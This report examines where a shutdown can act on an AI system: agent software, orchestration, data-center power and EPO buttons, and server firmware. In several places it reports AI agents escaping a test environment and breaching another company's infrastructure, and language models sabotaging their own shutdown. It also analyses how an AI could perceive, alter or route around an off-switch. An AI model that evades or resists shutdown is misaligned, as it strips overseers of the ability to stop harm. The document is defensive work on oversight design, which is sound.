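# Where to place a shutdown mechanism in an AI system

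## What a shutdown mechanism consists of and where it can act

A shutdown mechanism lets people, or a rule or monitor they have set up, halt an AI system while it is running. It is commonly called an off-switch or kill switch. The idea comes from industry. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for AI kill switches, traces it to emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that halt a nuclear reactor. In all of these, something outside the running process has the power to halt it.

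An AI system that serves the public runs on a stack of layers, from the electricity supply up to the server that receives users' requests. A shutdown can take effect at any of these layers, and the layer where it does is the shutdown point.

### The layers beneath one request

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to move a meeting and tell everyone invited. An agent here is a language model joined to an ordinary program that gives it tools, such as a mail account, a calendar and a web browser. The program sends the instruction in a request to the company that hosts the model.

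There the request first reaches the API gateway, the server that admits, routes or refuses requests to a model. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) describes a gateway that checks the request's key, looks up which machines are running the requested model, forwards the request to one of them and then returns the answer. The keys also give operators a means of control. In the hosting service that *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes, operators manage keys centrally and can see how much each user and project consumes.

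The orchestration layer sits behind the gateway. It is the software that starts, places, restarts and stops jobs across many machines. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source example. In the *Beyond Pre-Training* service, a controller keeps comparing what is running with a stored description of what should be running, and corrects any difference. Small installations have this layer too. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes a test system built on eight rented machines with one GPU each, which had a gateway, serving software and Kubernetes.

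The model consists of weights, which are learned numbers that can be copied as files. To answer a request, a machine needs a copy of the weights in the memory of an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that is built for the arithmetic AI models need. In the on-demand hosting that *Tangram* (2025) studies, the file stays in permanent storage. The platform loads a copy onto free GPUs when a request comes in and clears that copy after a short idle period.

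Further down is firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start and control its hardware. Many servers also have a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff switch the server on and off remotely. All of these layers need electricity. When grid power fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) provides power from batteries until generators start. An emergency power off (EPO) control disconnects all power to a computer room, including the batteries.

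Then the answer travels back up. What the model has produced is text, in this case a request to send some emails, and nobody receives anything until the agent's program, which holds the mail account, executes it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, makes much of this division between model and program. It means that halting one can leave the other going. The study lists six sites where someone can halt an agent, and what each halt misses:

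| Where the halt acts | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued |
| The program's links to tools | Use of one tool | Retries, a substitute tool, another route |
| The server running the program | That copy of the program | A fresh start on another server |
| The servers running the model | Answers to requests | The program, with tool calls already issued |
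| The compute hardware | Access to processors | Chips already in use, where the only control is on exports |
| The power supply | Equipment at that location | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt logs |

Perez does not list firmware separately or present the six sites as a complete list. Another site became apparent in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate with one another. An operator might also need to cut the channel between agents.

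### Trigger, signal path, actuator, target

A shutdown mechanism has four parts, whatever layer it acts at. The trigger is the person, rule or monitor that determines that a shutdown should happen. The signal path carries that decision to the actuator. The actuator carries out the shutdown and could be, for example, a circuit breaker or a command that ends a process. The target is what the actuator acts on. In the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant, sensors take a reading, a controller running software compares it with a threshold, and valves bring the plant to a defined safe state.

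A shutdown mechanism can fail even when its actuator works, if nobody triggers it. Perez reports two accidents on the same escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The escalator stopped both times someone acted, though two incidents can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response.

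AI companies have also had trigger failures. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity to OpenAI on June 27 and responders traced it to the agents, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Sometimes an alarm has nothing to detect, which is why *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) recommends a runtime control only where the event is observable before it happens.

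A trigger can also be too easy to pull. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

A signal path can also fail when the fault that needs fixing blocks access to the system. In December 2024, a new telemetry service overloaded the servers that OpenAI's engineers use to control their Kubernetes clusters. The engineers had a fix, but they needed those same servers to apply it. OpenAI (2024) called remediation "very slow because of the locked out effect". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) compares the outage with Facebook's in 2021, when engineers ran into similar trouble. Nobody was trying to shut down a dangerous model in either case, but a shutdown command sent over the same path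 would have met the same obstruction. This is the argument for an out-of-band path, which uses a separate channel from the controlled system.

### Pausing, stopping, revoking, deleting

Shutting down an AI system can mean several things. Pausing suspends a run and saves its state so that it can continue later. Stopping ends the process, and machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a stop first. Revoking access leaves the process running but removes a key, an account or a connection. Deleting removes the stored weights.

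Ways of stopping a model differ most in how easily an operator can reverse them. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users after a US export-control directive, and by July 1 Fable 5 was back in service worldwide. A company that deletes its only copy of a model cannot restore it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to preserve the weights when they carry out an ordered stop. Clearing a model from accelerator memory does not delete the stored weights, so the next request can load it again. Deletion also removes only the copies the operator holds. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very challenging.

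A command's label is a poor guide to which of these acts it performs. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined the pause, reject, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. None of the six consistently met an operator's expectation that no further action of the run takes effect once the stop is in force.

### A signal to stop, or a permission to run

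If anything blocks a stop signal from reaching the system, the system keeps running. A dead-man's switch instead stops the system unless someone regularly renews its permission to run, so blocking the channel stops the system.

Victorian railways partly worked this way. Crews protected a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it, and a driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed with caution. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the driver to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. Many process plants follow the same principle today, so that a loss of power or signal moves the process toward its safe state. For AI, researchers have proposed accelerators that stop operating unless their license is periodically renewed. Perez welcomes this default but adds that it is only as good as whoever decides on renewal and the evidence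 they have.

One drawback is that a broken cable halts a healthy system. The design also assumes that "off" is the safe state, which isn't always true. In July 2013 a train loaded with crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes had been applied to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running engine to maintain their pressure. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut its engine down, as railway instructions directed, and no other engine was running. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing forty-seven people.

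### Perceive, influence, route around

Unlike an escalator or a train, an AI agent might work against its own shutdown mechanism. In experiments, some language models have sabotaged theirs. Three questions therefore apply to each layer: can the AI system detect the mechanism, can it alter the trigger, signal path or actuator, and can it route around the mechanism and keep running even after the actuator has worked?

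A lamp on an ordinary wall switch has no part that can detect or move the switch, and no other source of current once the circuit is open.

Suppose a second lamp contains a small computer that controls the lamp's own socket. To turn the lamp off, someone sends the computer a message, and the computer opens the contact. The lamp can perceive the message because it passes through the lamp. The lamp can also influence the switch because its software determines whether the contact opens, so a bug or an instruction to stay lit until midnight is enough to defeat the switch. Whether the lamp can also route around the switch depends on what else it has, such as a battery or control over the socket next to it. Both lamps turn off through the same kind of metal contact, but control over that contact sits in a different place in each.

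The three answers can differ. The first lamp could route around its switch if it had a battery, but it still couldn't perceive or influence the switch. If it had a voltmeter instead, it could perceive the switch but not influence it or route around it.

For an AI agent, the answers depend heavily on the program around the model. Perez points out that text in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so revoking a credential or severing a connection will stop it, whatever the model writes. The study concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. That requirement is sound, but meeting it takes work even where no AI is involved, because a protective layer that runs on software can itself be tampered with. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware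 built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, the devices meant to bring it to a safe state.

### What a shutdown cannot take back

In the earlier example of the agent asked to move a meeting, if someone cuts the power after the emails have gone out, the guests still have them. Khan calls the moment after which a tool can no longer revoke its action the "commit point". A shutdown after that point can't undo the action, whichever layer the shutdown acts on. Orders, payments and altered records stay as the agent left them, and tasks it has already handed to other systems may still go ahead.

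In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process in which it takes part. They grant that switching off a model is often a practical and effective safeguard when it runs on known infrastructure. But the simple case for the off-switch assumes that people identify the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. Acting in time is hard because people have to detect a problem, understand it, decide and then intervene, while others may already be acting on what the system has produced. Stopping the system at that stage may prevent further damage, but it doesn't undo the earlier consequences. Automatic limits can shorten the delay by acting on a warning sign before anyone understands it.

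Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual. They measure no incidents and say that their formulas are uncalibrated, so the analysis does not show how often a shutdown comes too late. The limit itself hardly needs data, since a switch acts only on what is connected to it. Perez illustrates how much harm this limit could cause with a scenario in which an agent that allocates energy diverts power away from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and the water supply takes days to return.

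The worry that interruption may itself do harm also appears in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It defines an off-switch as a mechanism that allows for the effective shutdown of a system, and gives two reasons why shutdown is hard: AI systems are distributed, and critical tasks such as driving have to pass to a specialized back-up when the AI stops. The main research problem it identifies is to implement reliable mechanisms and integrate them into working systems. Systems that actively prevent humans from shutting them down are listed separately as an additional difficulty, so the paper treats the ordinary engineering as unfinished even for systems that don't resist.

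Perez analyzed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system, while cases of informational, economic or societal harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to stop it. The percentages are best treated as approximate because two language models coded the incidents, though they followed a protocol fixed in advance.

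## Cutting the electrical power

Cutting the electrical power can stop an AI system because no program runs without it. But data centers have batteries and generators to keep the computers running when the outside supply fails, so the effect of a cut depends mostly on whether it is made upstream or downstream of them.

### From the grid connection to the server

Electricity reaches a large data center over a high-voltage line. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear, a set of heavy breakers and switches, distributes the power across the site. A transfer switch selects either the grid or the site's own generators as the source. Power then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to distribution units, which divide it among rows of racks. The power supply inside each server converts it to the low voltages that chips need.

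UPS designs differ in where they keep their stored energy. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, describes centralized units that each serve 2 to 5 MW of load from a bank of batteries. Decentralized designs put units of 3 to 4 kW in the racks, so the batteries are beside the servers and downstream of most of the breakers. Some sites instead use a flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

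Data centers switch to backup power quickly when grid voltage sags. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine article by Shalin Savalia, describes the sequence: a switch operates within a fraction of an alternating-current cycle, the batteries take over, a signal starts the generators, and the computers keep running without losing a transaction. Savalia designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

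Opening the circuit has a different effect at each stage:

| Where the circuit opens | What loses power | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Nothing in the server rooms, if the backup works | The whole site, on batteries and then generators |
| Switchgear that feeds the UPS | The UPS input, from grid and generators alike | Servers, until the batteries run down |
| UPS output | The racks that the unit serves | Racks with a second feed or their own batteries |
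| Distribution unit | One group of racks | Servers with a second feed, and all other racks |
| Server power supply | One server, once every supply in it is off | Every other server |
| Full EPO | The room, its batteries and its dedicated cooling | Other rooms and sites, and any battery outside the EPO circuit |

Second feeds are common. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, reports that 44 percent of respondents mostly use "2N" power equipment, meaning two complete sets that can each carry the full load. Another 40 percent mostly keep one spare unit. At a 2N site, opening a breaker on one path takes down only equipment with a single power cord. To stop one server, staff can unplug all its cords or switch it off remotely through its BMC.

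### Two days or a few seconds

A site that draws 100 MW might have enough battery for five minutes at full load and enough fuel for 48 hours. The batteries would hold about 8.3 MWh, and the fuel would yield 4,800 MWh, nearly 600 times as much.

If the utility opens the grid connection, the batteries carry the site until the generators start, and the servers keep running for 48 hours, or longer if a fuel truck arrives. If the generators don't start, the site stops after five minutes. An operator who wants a grid cut to take effect the same day therefore has to keep the generators off as well, and even then an agent could send many emails before the batteries run out. A full emergency power-off (EPO) stops everything within seconds.

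Backup power sometimes fails. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports the most common causes of major power-related outages among 129 respondents who had suffered them. UPS failure came first at 39 percent, followed by transfer switches at 34 percent and generators at 28 percent. Because every respondent had already had an outage, the figures don't give the odds that backup will fail in any particular grid cut. But since it can fail, whoever orders a grid cut to shut down a site won't know beforehand whether the site will stop in minutes or keep running for days.

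### Gigawatts on backup in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, and an incident on July 10, 2024 showed how they respond to grid trouble on a large scale. A lightning arrester failed and put a 230 kV transmission line out of action. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, and NERC established that all of it came from data centers. DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of facilities at 60.

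The data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected that load and moved it to backup power. Most of it switched because of a control that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the site switches to backup and stays there until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third dip, sixteen seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

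A larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026, when part of a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230 kV line (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, 2,970 MW of data center load first moved to backup. The sudden loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to transfer. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of those two figures, and its findings are still preliminary. This was the largest such transfer PJM has had. Earlier ones in July 2024 and February 2025 were about 1,500 MW each. The customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

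The two events show that backup systems will take over gigawatts of load automatically. In 2024, they also kept most of it for hours after the grid had recovered. But both grid disturbances were brief, and neither involved an attempt to shut down computers. Neither event lasted long enough to test a two-day fuel supply. The official records measure electrical load rather than computing, so they don't establish whether every server stayed up.

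During the 2026 reconnection attempts, one data center fed power back into the faulted line. A utility that opens its own breaker therefore can't assume that the wires on the customer's side are dead.

The events also show how a mass disconnection affects the rest of the grid. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, and frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, against a normal 60. Operators had to reduce generation and correct the voltage, and the imbalance was back within its limit in nine minutes. If someone with legal authority ordered many AI sites off the grid at once, operators would face the same problem, so they would need the sites to disconnect in stages. Reconnection also needs care, and NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on how quickly their load may return.

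In July 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file its first reliability standards for data centers and similar loads by December 31. PJM expects requirements for riding through voltage dips to follow in 2027. These rules would keep data centers connected to the grid through short disturbances, but wouldn't reduce their batteries or fuel.

### Sites that make their own power

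Cutting grid power would have even less effect at some of the newest AI sites. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that 59 data centers, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, plan to build their own power supply from gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. A narrower count covers 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, for which on-site power is the main supply. These are still plans, and one energy investor quoted by Axios expects that many will never be built.

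A utility can't cut power to a site with no grid connection. The nearest equivalent is to stop the site's turbines or their gas supply, but backup generators may keep it running. In July 2026, the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel generators. On-site power isn't always so dependable. A much larger campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

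### The emergency power-off button

The EPO exists to spare firefighters from working among live equipment, not to control software. Most of what is odd about it as an off-switch for AI follows from that.

In *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Donelan (2021) traces the button to IBM's mainframes. In the 1950s IBM published specifications for computer rooms, which everyone else copied. The company wanted to use wiring methods that ordinary rules did not allow, and insurers wanted the computers protected from fire because they could cost more than the building.

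A fire at the Pentagon in 1959 prompted rule makers to act. According to a local account quoted in TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010), the fire broke out in an Air Force computer room with no sprinklers, fed on magnetic tape and burned for more than five hours. King, in *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure*, blames tape stored too close to an incandescent lamp. The cost is uncertain, with figures of $30 million in the local account and a little over $6 million in TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*

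Three years later the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) issued the standard now known as NFPA 75, which covers fire protection for computer equipment. It has legal force only where a local authority adopts it. The 2013 edition called for power to the equipment to shut off automatically when a gas fire-suppression system discharges, unless a risk analysis showed that the equipment had to stay on.

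The button itself comes mainly from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which the NFPA also publishes. The article allows looser wiring methods in exchange for an EPO, though many people read it as requiring one in every computer room. *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, published in EC&M, a magazine for electrical engineers, describes the exchange. Many computer rooms blow cooling air through the space under a raised floor. The general code restricts the kinds of cable allowed in such a space and requires installers to fasten them in place. A room that follows Article 645 may use looser methods, which make it much easier to move equipment around but add to the fire risk. In return, the owner must provide a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or zone, shut off its dedicated cooling and close the fire and smoke dampers.

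An owner who wires the room to the general code can omit the button. Donelan, who has designed data centers this way, writes that technology companies around the world copied the approach. He is describing his own influence, but his reading of the code agrees with EC&M's.

### How the button became optional

Until 2011, a room that accepted these terms needed a button at each principal exit, within reach of anyone leaving. Data center operators hated this requirement. In 2007, members of two industry groups, AFCOM and the Uptime Institute, began lobbying for changes to the code, and the 2011 edition relaxed the rule in two ways. Owners could agree with the local authority on a less exposed place for the button, such as a locked room that firefighters can open. Owners who met stricter conditions could omit the button.

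Under the conditions quoted in EC&M, the site must have an approved procedure for removing power and stopping air movement, and qualified people must be available at all times to advise emergency crews. It must also have smoke detection, suitable fire suppression and compliant cabling under the floor. The exemption covers systems that need to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Business continuity is a broad term, so a company that sells access to a large model could plausibly claim the exemption on that ground if the local authority agreed.

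Firefighters gave up the button reluctantly. Richard Schlosser, an engineer who worked on the change, told TechTarget that they considered the change a big step backwards for safety. Their worry also applies to AI shutdown, because at a site without a button, shutdown depends on a trained employee carrying out a written procedure. That makes an accidental shutdown much less likely, but it takes longer and works only if the employee is there and willing. An AI data center may therefore have no single button that turns everything off.

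### What the button reaches

An emergency power-off (EPO) system disconnects only what someone has wired to it. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes a computer with built-in batteries that keep it running when the room's EPO operates. To prevent this, the installer has to run a cable from the room's EPO system to the computer's own emergency power-off panel. The room control then disconnects the internal battery too, and the computer loses whatever was in its working memory. An inspector therefore has to check that the EPO disconnects the rack-level batteries in a decentralized uninterruptible power supply (UPS), as well as any central ones, before relying on it.

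Bypasses also need to be checked. Trinity Information Services, a healthcare company in Michigan, lost power to a new data center when its EPO was activated on Easter Sunday 2003, just as clinical applications were coming online. The fire marshal then let the company leave the EPO in bypass, so that pressing a button would do nothing unless staff had enabled the system first. In 2008 the EPO shut the site down again, because the building plans had missed a loop in the wiring that ran around the bypass. The people in charge had believed for years that the EPO was disabled. Mistaking a bypassed button for a live one would be worse in an emergency, and the two look the same from the outside.

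Lacking a quick way to cut the power can make an emergency at a site worse. When fire destroyed a data center owned by the French company OVHcloud in Strasbourg in March 2021, cutting the power was reportedly slow.

### Pressed by mistake and on purpose

Accidental shutoffs usually happen when people leaving the room mistake the EPO button for the one that opens the door. TechTarget recommends clear labels and a lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm.

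It is hard to establish how often people press emergency power-off (EPO) buttons by accident. Much of the industry's folklore about it rests on a figure from Ponemon Institute's *National Survey on Data Center Outages* (2010), which was sponsored by Emerson Network Power, a maker of power equipment. Ponemon surveyed 453 people responsible for data centers in US organizations. Among the 80 percent who knew the root cause of at least some of their outages, 51 percent cited "accidental EPO/human error". That category includes every other kind of human mistake, so the share for EPOs alone could be much smaller. The figure is also the share of those respondents who had seen such an outage, not the share of outages with this cause. A repeat of the survey, summarized in EC&M's *Ponemon Survey Finds Data Center Outages Still an Issue*, put the figure at 48 percent. Accidental EPO presses are not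 among the seven most common causes of power-related outages in the 2026 outage analysis by Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk.

Deliberate presses are rarer than accidental ones and better documented. Late on Sunday, April 15, 2007, a contract system administrator pressed the EPO button at the Folsom data center of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. The button had a glass cover, according to UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007), but a cover does little to stop someone who intends to press the button. *Admin Faces Prison for Trying to Axe California Power Grid* (McMillan, 2007) reports that the man was in a dispute with co-workers and had discovered minutes earlier that he no longer had his computer privileges. He still had access to the room after his account was revoked.

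McMillan reports that the data center was down for about two hours, that 20 technicians needed about seven hours to restore it fully, and that the outage cost an estimated $14,000. CAISO's *Attachment to CEO Report* (2007) describes a narrower failure. The power cut hit several computer systems that handled market data, the markets were working again by 3 a.m., and the grid was unaffected. A state investigator thought that pressing the button in the morning would have been far more serious.

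The case illustrates a problem with giving an AI system a large, accessible off-switch. If a button works whatever the software does, an angry contractor can use it too. Putting the button behind a locked door would keep out the contractor, but also a bystander who notices something wrong at night.

### What an abrupt cut costs

A sudden loss of power wipes working memory and gives programs no chance to close their files. Donnellan and colleagues point out in their outage analysis that even a short interruption can lead to a long recovery, because systems have to restart and bring their data back into agreement, and staff may have to repair or replace damaged equipment. They give no figure for how often equipment is damaged. Operators of AI training sites have practice at recovery because they already stop and restart runs repeatedly to deal with failed components. A major power failure can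 still destroy a lot of work, even if no customer notices it.

In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 71 percent of 77 respondents who had suffered a significant, serious or severe outage said their worst one cost $100,000 or more, and 19 percent said it cost more than $1 million. These figures give only a rough idea of the cost of cutting the power, because they cover unplanned outages from all causes. A planned shutdown that lets programs save their work first should cost less, but it takes longer, and an operator who believes that a model is doing harm may not want to wait.

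Much of the harm may fall on people who have nothing to do with AI. The same survey found that third-party facilities and services now handle a larger share of computing workloads than company-owned data centers. In a shared building, a room-wide EPO also shuts down other customers' systems, and some of those customers may be hospitals or emergency services. This is the strongest practical argument against using an EPO for anything short of a real emergency.

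### Unplugging only the AI servers

A narrower proposal is to unplug the AI servers and leave the rest of the building running. This suits a lasting halt better than an emergency, since someone has to find the right machines first. Inspectors could also use it to verify compliance with an international agreement, because they can check that a server has no power cord attached without knowing anything about the model that used to run on it.

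Finding the right machines is hard, and electricity use is only a rough guide. AI racks often draw a lot of power, but so do other racks. In the 2026 survey, 24 percent of operators had at least one rack drawing 30 kW or more, and operators most often named ordinary business software as the workload driving their densest racks. AI training and scientific computing were the most common answers only above 50 kW.

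In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose starting with the chips. Countries would agree on which ones count as AI chips, and inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. These inspections could begin immediately because they require permission to enter but no new technology. Inferring what chips are doing from their power consumption is much less promising. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult when a well-resourced government is trying to hide something, though temporary access to the code would help.

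Unplugging AI servers is easier to verify than supervising them, because a country only has to prove that the servers stay unplugged, not what they are computing. However, unplugged servers can't do permitted work either. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors would also have to cover fairly small sites.

### Perceive, influence, route around

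Software can get a lot of information about the power supply. Accelerators report their own power draw, and many UPS units can alert the servers they feed when the site is running on battery, so that programs have time to save their work. Operators also collect readings from across the building, and Donnellan and colleagues describe their growing demand for live data that helps them find spare capacity and adapt to AI workloads. Whether an AI system can see any of this depends on which readings the operator makes available to it, and a full EPO leaves it almost no time to act on them.

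How much influence an AI system could have over a power shutdown depends on what operators let it control. In the 2026 survey, 71 percent of respondents would trust a properly trained AI system to analyze sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31 percent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits. Just 16 percent would let it automatically change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment, the category that includes the breakers, transfer switches and UPS units used to carry out a power shutdown. These figures measure what respondents would permit, not what they had installed, and they don't separate language models from older kinds of AI. Few organizations have experience with AI designed for data center operations, and those that do have been slow to publish results.

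In March 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of Energy warned that attackers had gained access to internet-connected uninterruptible power supplies, and advised operators to take the management interfaces off the internet. Those attackers were people, but software with the same network access could use the same controls.

An EPO button wired straight to the breakers has no software in its signal path, like the wall switch in the earlier example. But operators can also link the buttons together, control them centrally or attach them to a building control system, as TechTarget notes. Each of these arrangements can add a computer between the button and the breaker, and that computer's security then matters too.

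When the grid fails, a data center automatically routes around the cut, without any action by the AI system. A full EPO that reaches every battery leaves no such route inside the room, but it doesn't affect copies of the model running at other sites. Continuing to operate from another site is ordinary. For example, the day after the EPO incident, a threat forced CAISO to evacuate its Folsom campus, and it ran the grid from a second control center until the staff returned that evening.

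## Switching off through firmware

An operator who wants to stop one AI server can switch it off through its baseboard management controller (BMC) instead of cutting the power to the room. Firmware can also keep a machine from starting with altered software. In one published design, firmware would make an accelerator stop computing unless a regulator kept renewing its license.

### What firmware controls

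Firmware runs in many parts of a server. *Redfish APIs Support*, a page in the manual for NVIDIA's DGX B300 AI server, shows a sample inventory with 66 entries. An administrator can update the firmware of the BMC, the BIOS (which starts the main processors), up to twelve power supplies and the switches that carry data between components. Firmware for the GPU tray comes as a single bundle.

An accelerator's own firmware starts the chip when the power comes on, before any driver or model loads. Firmware is attractive as a shutdown point mainly because a check placed there takes effect before the AI system is running on the machine.

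### Power-off over a separate network

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own firmware and runs independently of the server's operating system. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) notes that a BMC keeps working while the server is off, as long as the BMC has power.

Suppose a server's operating system has frozen while its GPUs are still working on a job. An engineer connects to the BMC over the management network and logs in through a web page, or sends a command in Redfish, a standard set of commands for managing servers. The BMC checks the login and the user's privileges, then switches off the server's main power without involving the operating system. Extreme Networks' *Increase BMC Security* describes the same ability in IPMI, an older standard, and notes that without it an administrator would have to go to the machine in person.

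NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* lists five power actions for the B300: power on, power off, power cycle, hard reset and orderly shutdown. An orderly shutdown goes through the operating system, which closes its programs first. It therefore doesn't work on a frozen machine, and it relies on software that an AI system might have altered. A forced power-off doesn't need the operating system, but it loses unsaved work, as pulling the power cords would.

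The BMC can also switch the server back on, so anyone with a BMC login can undo the shutdown. Before restarting the server, an engineer can use the BMC to change the boot order, the list of places where the server looks for an operating system. The server can then start from a clean copy of the operating system on the network instead of from its own disk.

These methods work best when the BMC is on a separate network. NVIDIA's *Security*, which covers the earlier B200 server, describes a dedicated BMC port and recommends connecting it to a separate management network behind a firewall. NVIDIA follows that advice in its deployment guide for B200 clusters, where staff reach the BMCs over an out-of-band network and the GPUs exchange data over a different one.

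Engineers locked out of the cluster software, as OpenAI's were in December 2024, could still switch servers off through firmware, provided that nothing on the management path depends on the failed systems. Logins are an easy dependency to miss. The B300's baseboard management controller (BMC) can check users against a company-wide directory, and if that directory runs on the affected machines, staff will need a local account on the BMC.

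Each BMC controls one server, so to stop a service that runs on several hundred servers, the operator has to send the command to each server's BMC. Management software makes this practical, but the NSA warns that intruders can abuse the same capability to spread disruptive instructions across a network.

### Signed code and refused versions

Secure boot controls what a device runs when its power returns, which cutting the power doesn't do. It lets the device start only code that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer signs each firmware release with a private key, and the device holds the matching public key in memory that is hard to change. When the device powers on, a first piece of code checks the signature on the next stage and starts it only if the signature is valid. That stage then checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system loads.

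In NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, a separate security device checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may boot from it, according to a product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024).

Firmware signatures remain valid after someone discovers a flaw in the code, so without a further check, an owner could reinstall an old release that has a known hole or predates a restriction the manufacturer added. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. If the minimum is 7, the device rejects version 6 even though its signature is genuine. Once someone installs version 8 and raises the minimum to 8, the device also rejects version 7.

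The protection depends on someone raising the minimum version number. Petrie points out that a single flawed release could stay usable indefinitely on chips whose owners stopped updating before the fix. By default, the B300 installs firmware on a component only if it is newer than what is already there, but an administrator can override this with one setting. This default guards against mistakes, but a shutdown mechanism that relies on refusing old firmware needs a hardware counter to enforce the refusal.

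Secure boot supports shutdown indirectly, by making it hard to replace firmware that contains an off-switch with a version that lacks one. It cannot stop a machine that is already running.

### Measured boot and the sealed key

Measured boot records which software started, whether or not anything checked its signature. It stores this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with special registers. NVIDIA's *fTPM Boot Flow* describes a version that covers the boot loaders, the firmware and the kernel (the core of the operating system).

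Each stage computes a hash of the next stage before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if the file changes at all. Juniper Networks' *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* explains that the TPM hashes each new fingerprint together with the value already in the register, so the final value depends on every stage and on their order. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. The chain has to begin with something trustworthy, and the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, requires that nobody be able to alter the first program.

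Sealing makes the record useful for control. An operator can lock a key to a particular register value, and the TPM releases the key only when the register holds that value again. Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals* gives the example of disk encryption, where the data stays locked until the hardware or software conditions are met.

For example, suppose an AI server keeps its model weights on an encrypted disk and the key is sealed in the TPM. Instead of using a real hash, we update the register by multiplying its old value by 31, adding the new fingerprint and keeping the last three digits. The left half of the table shows a startup with the approved firmware, and the right half shows one with modified firmware.

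| Stage | Approved: fingerprint | Approved: register | Changed: fingerprint | Changed: register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | none | 000 | none | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 967 | 967 |
| Boot loader | 839 | 611 | 839 | 816 |
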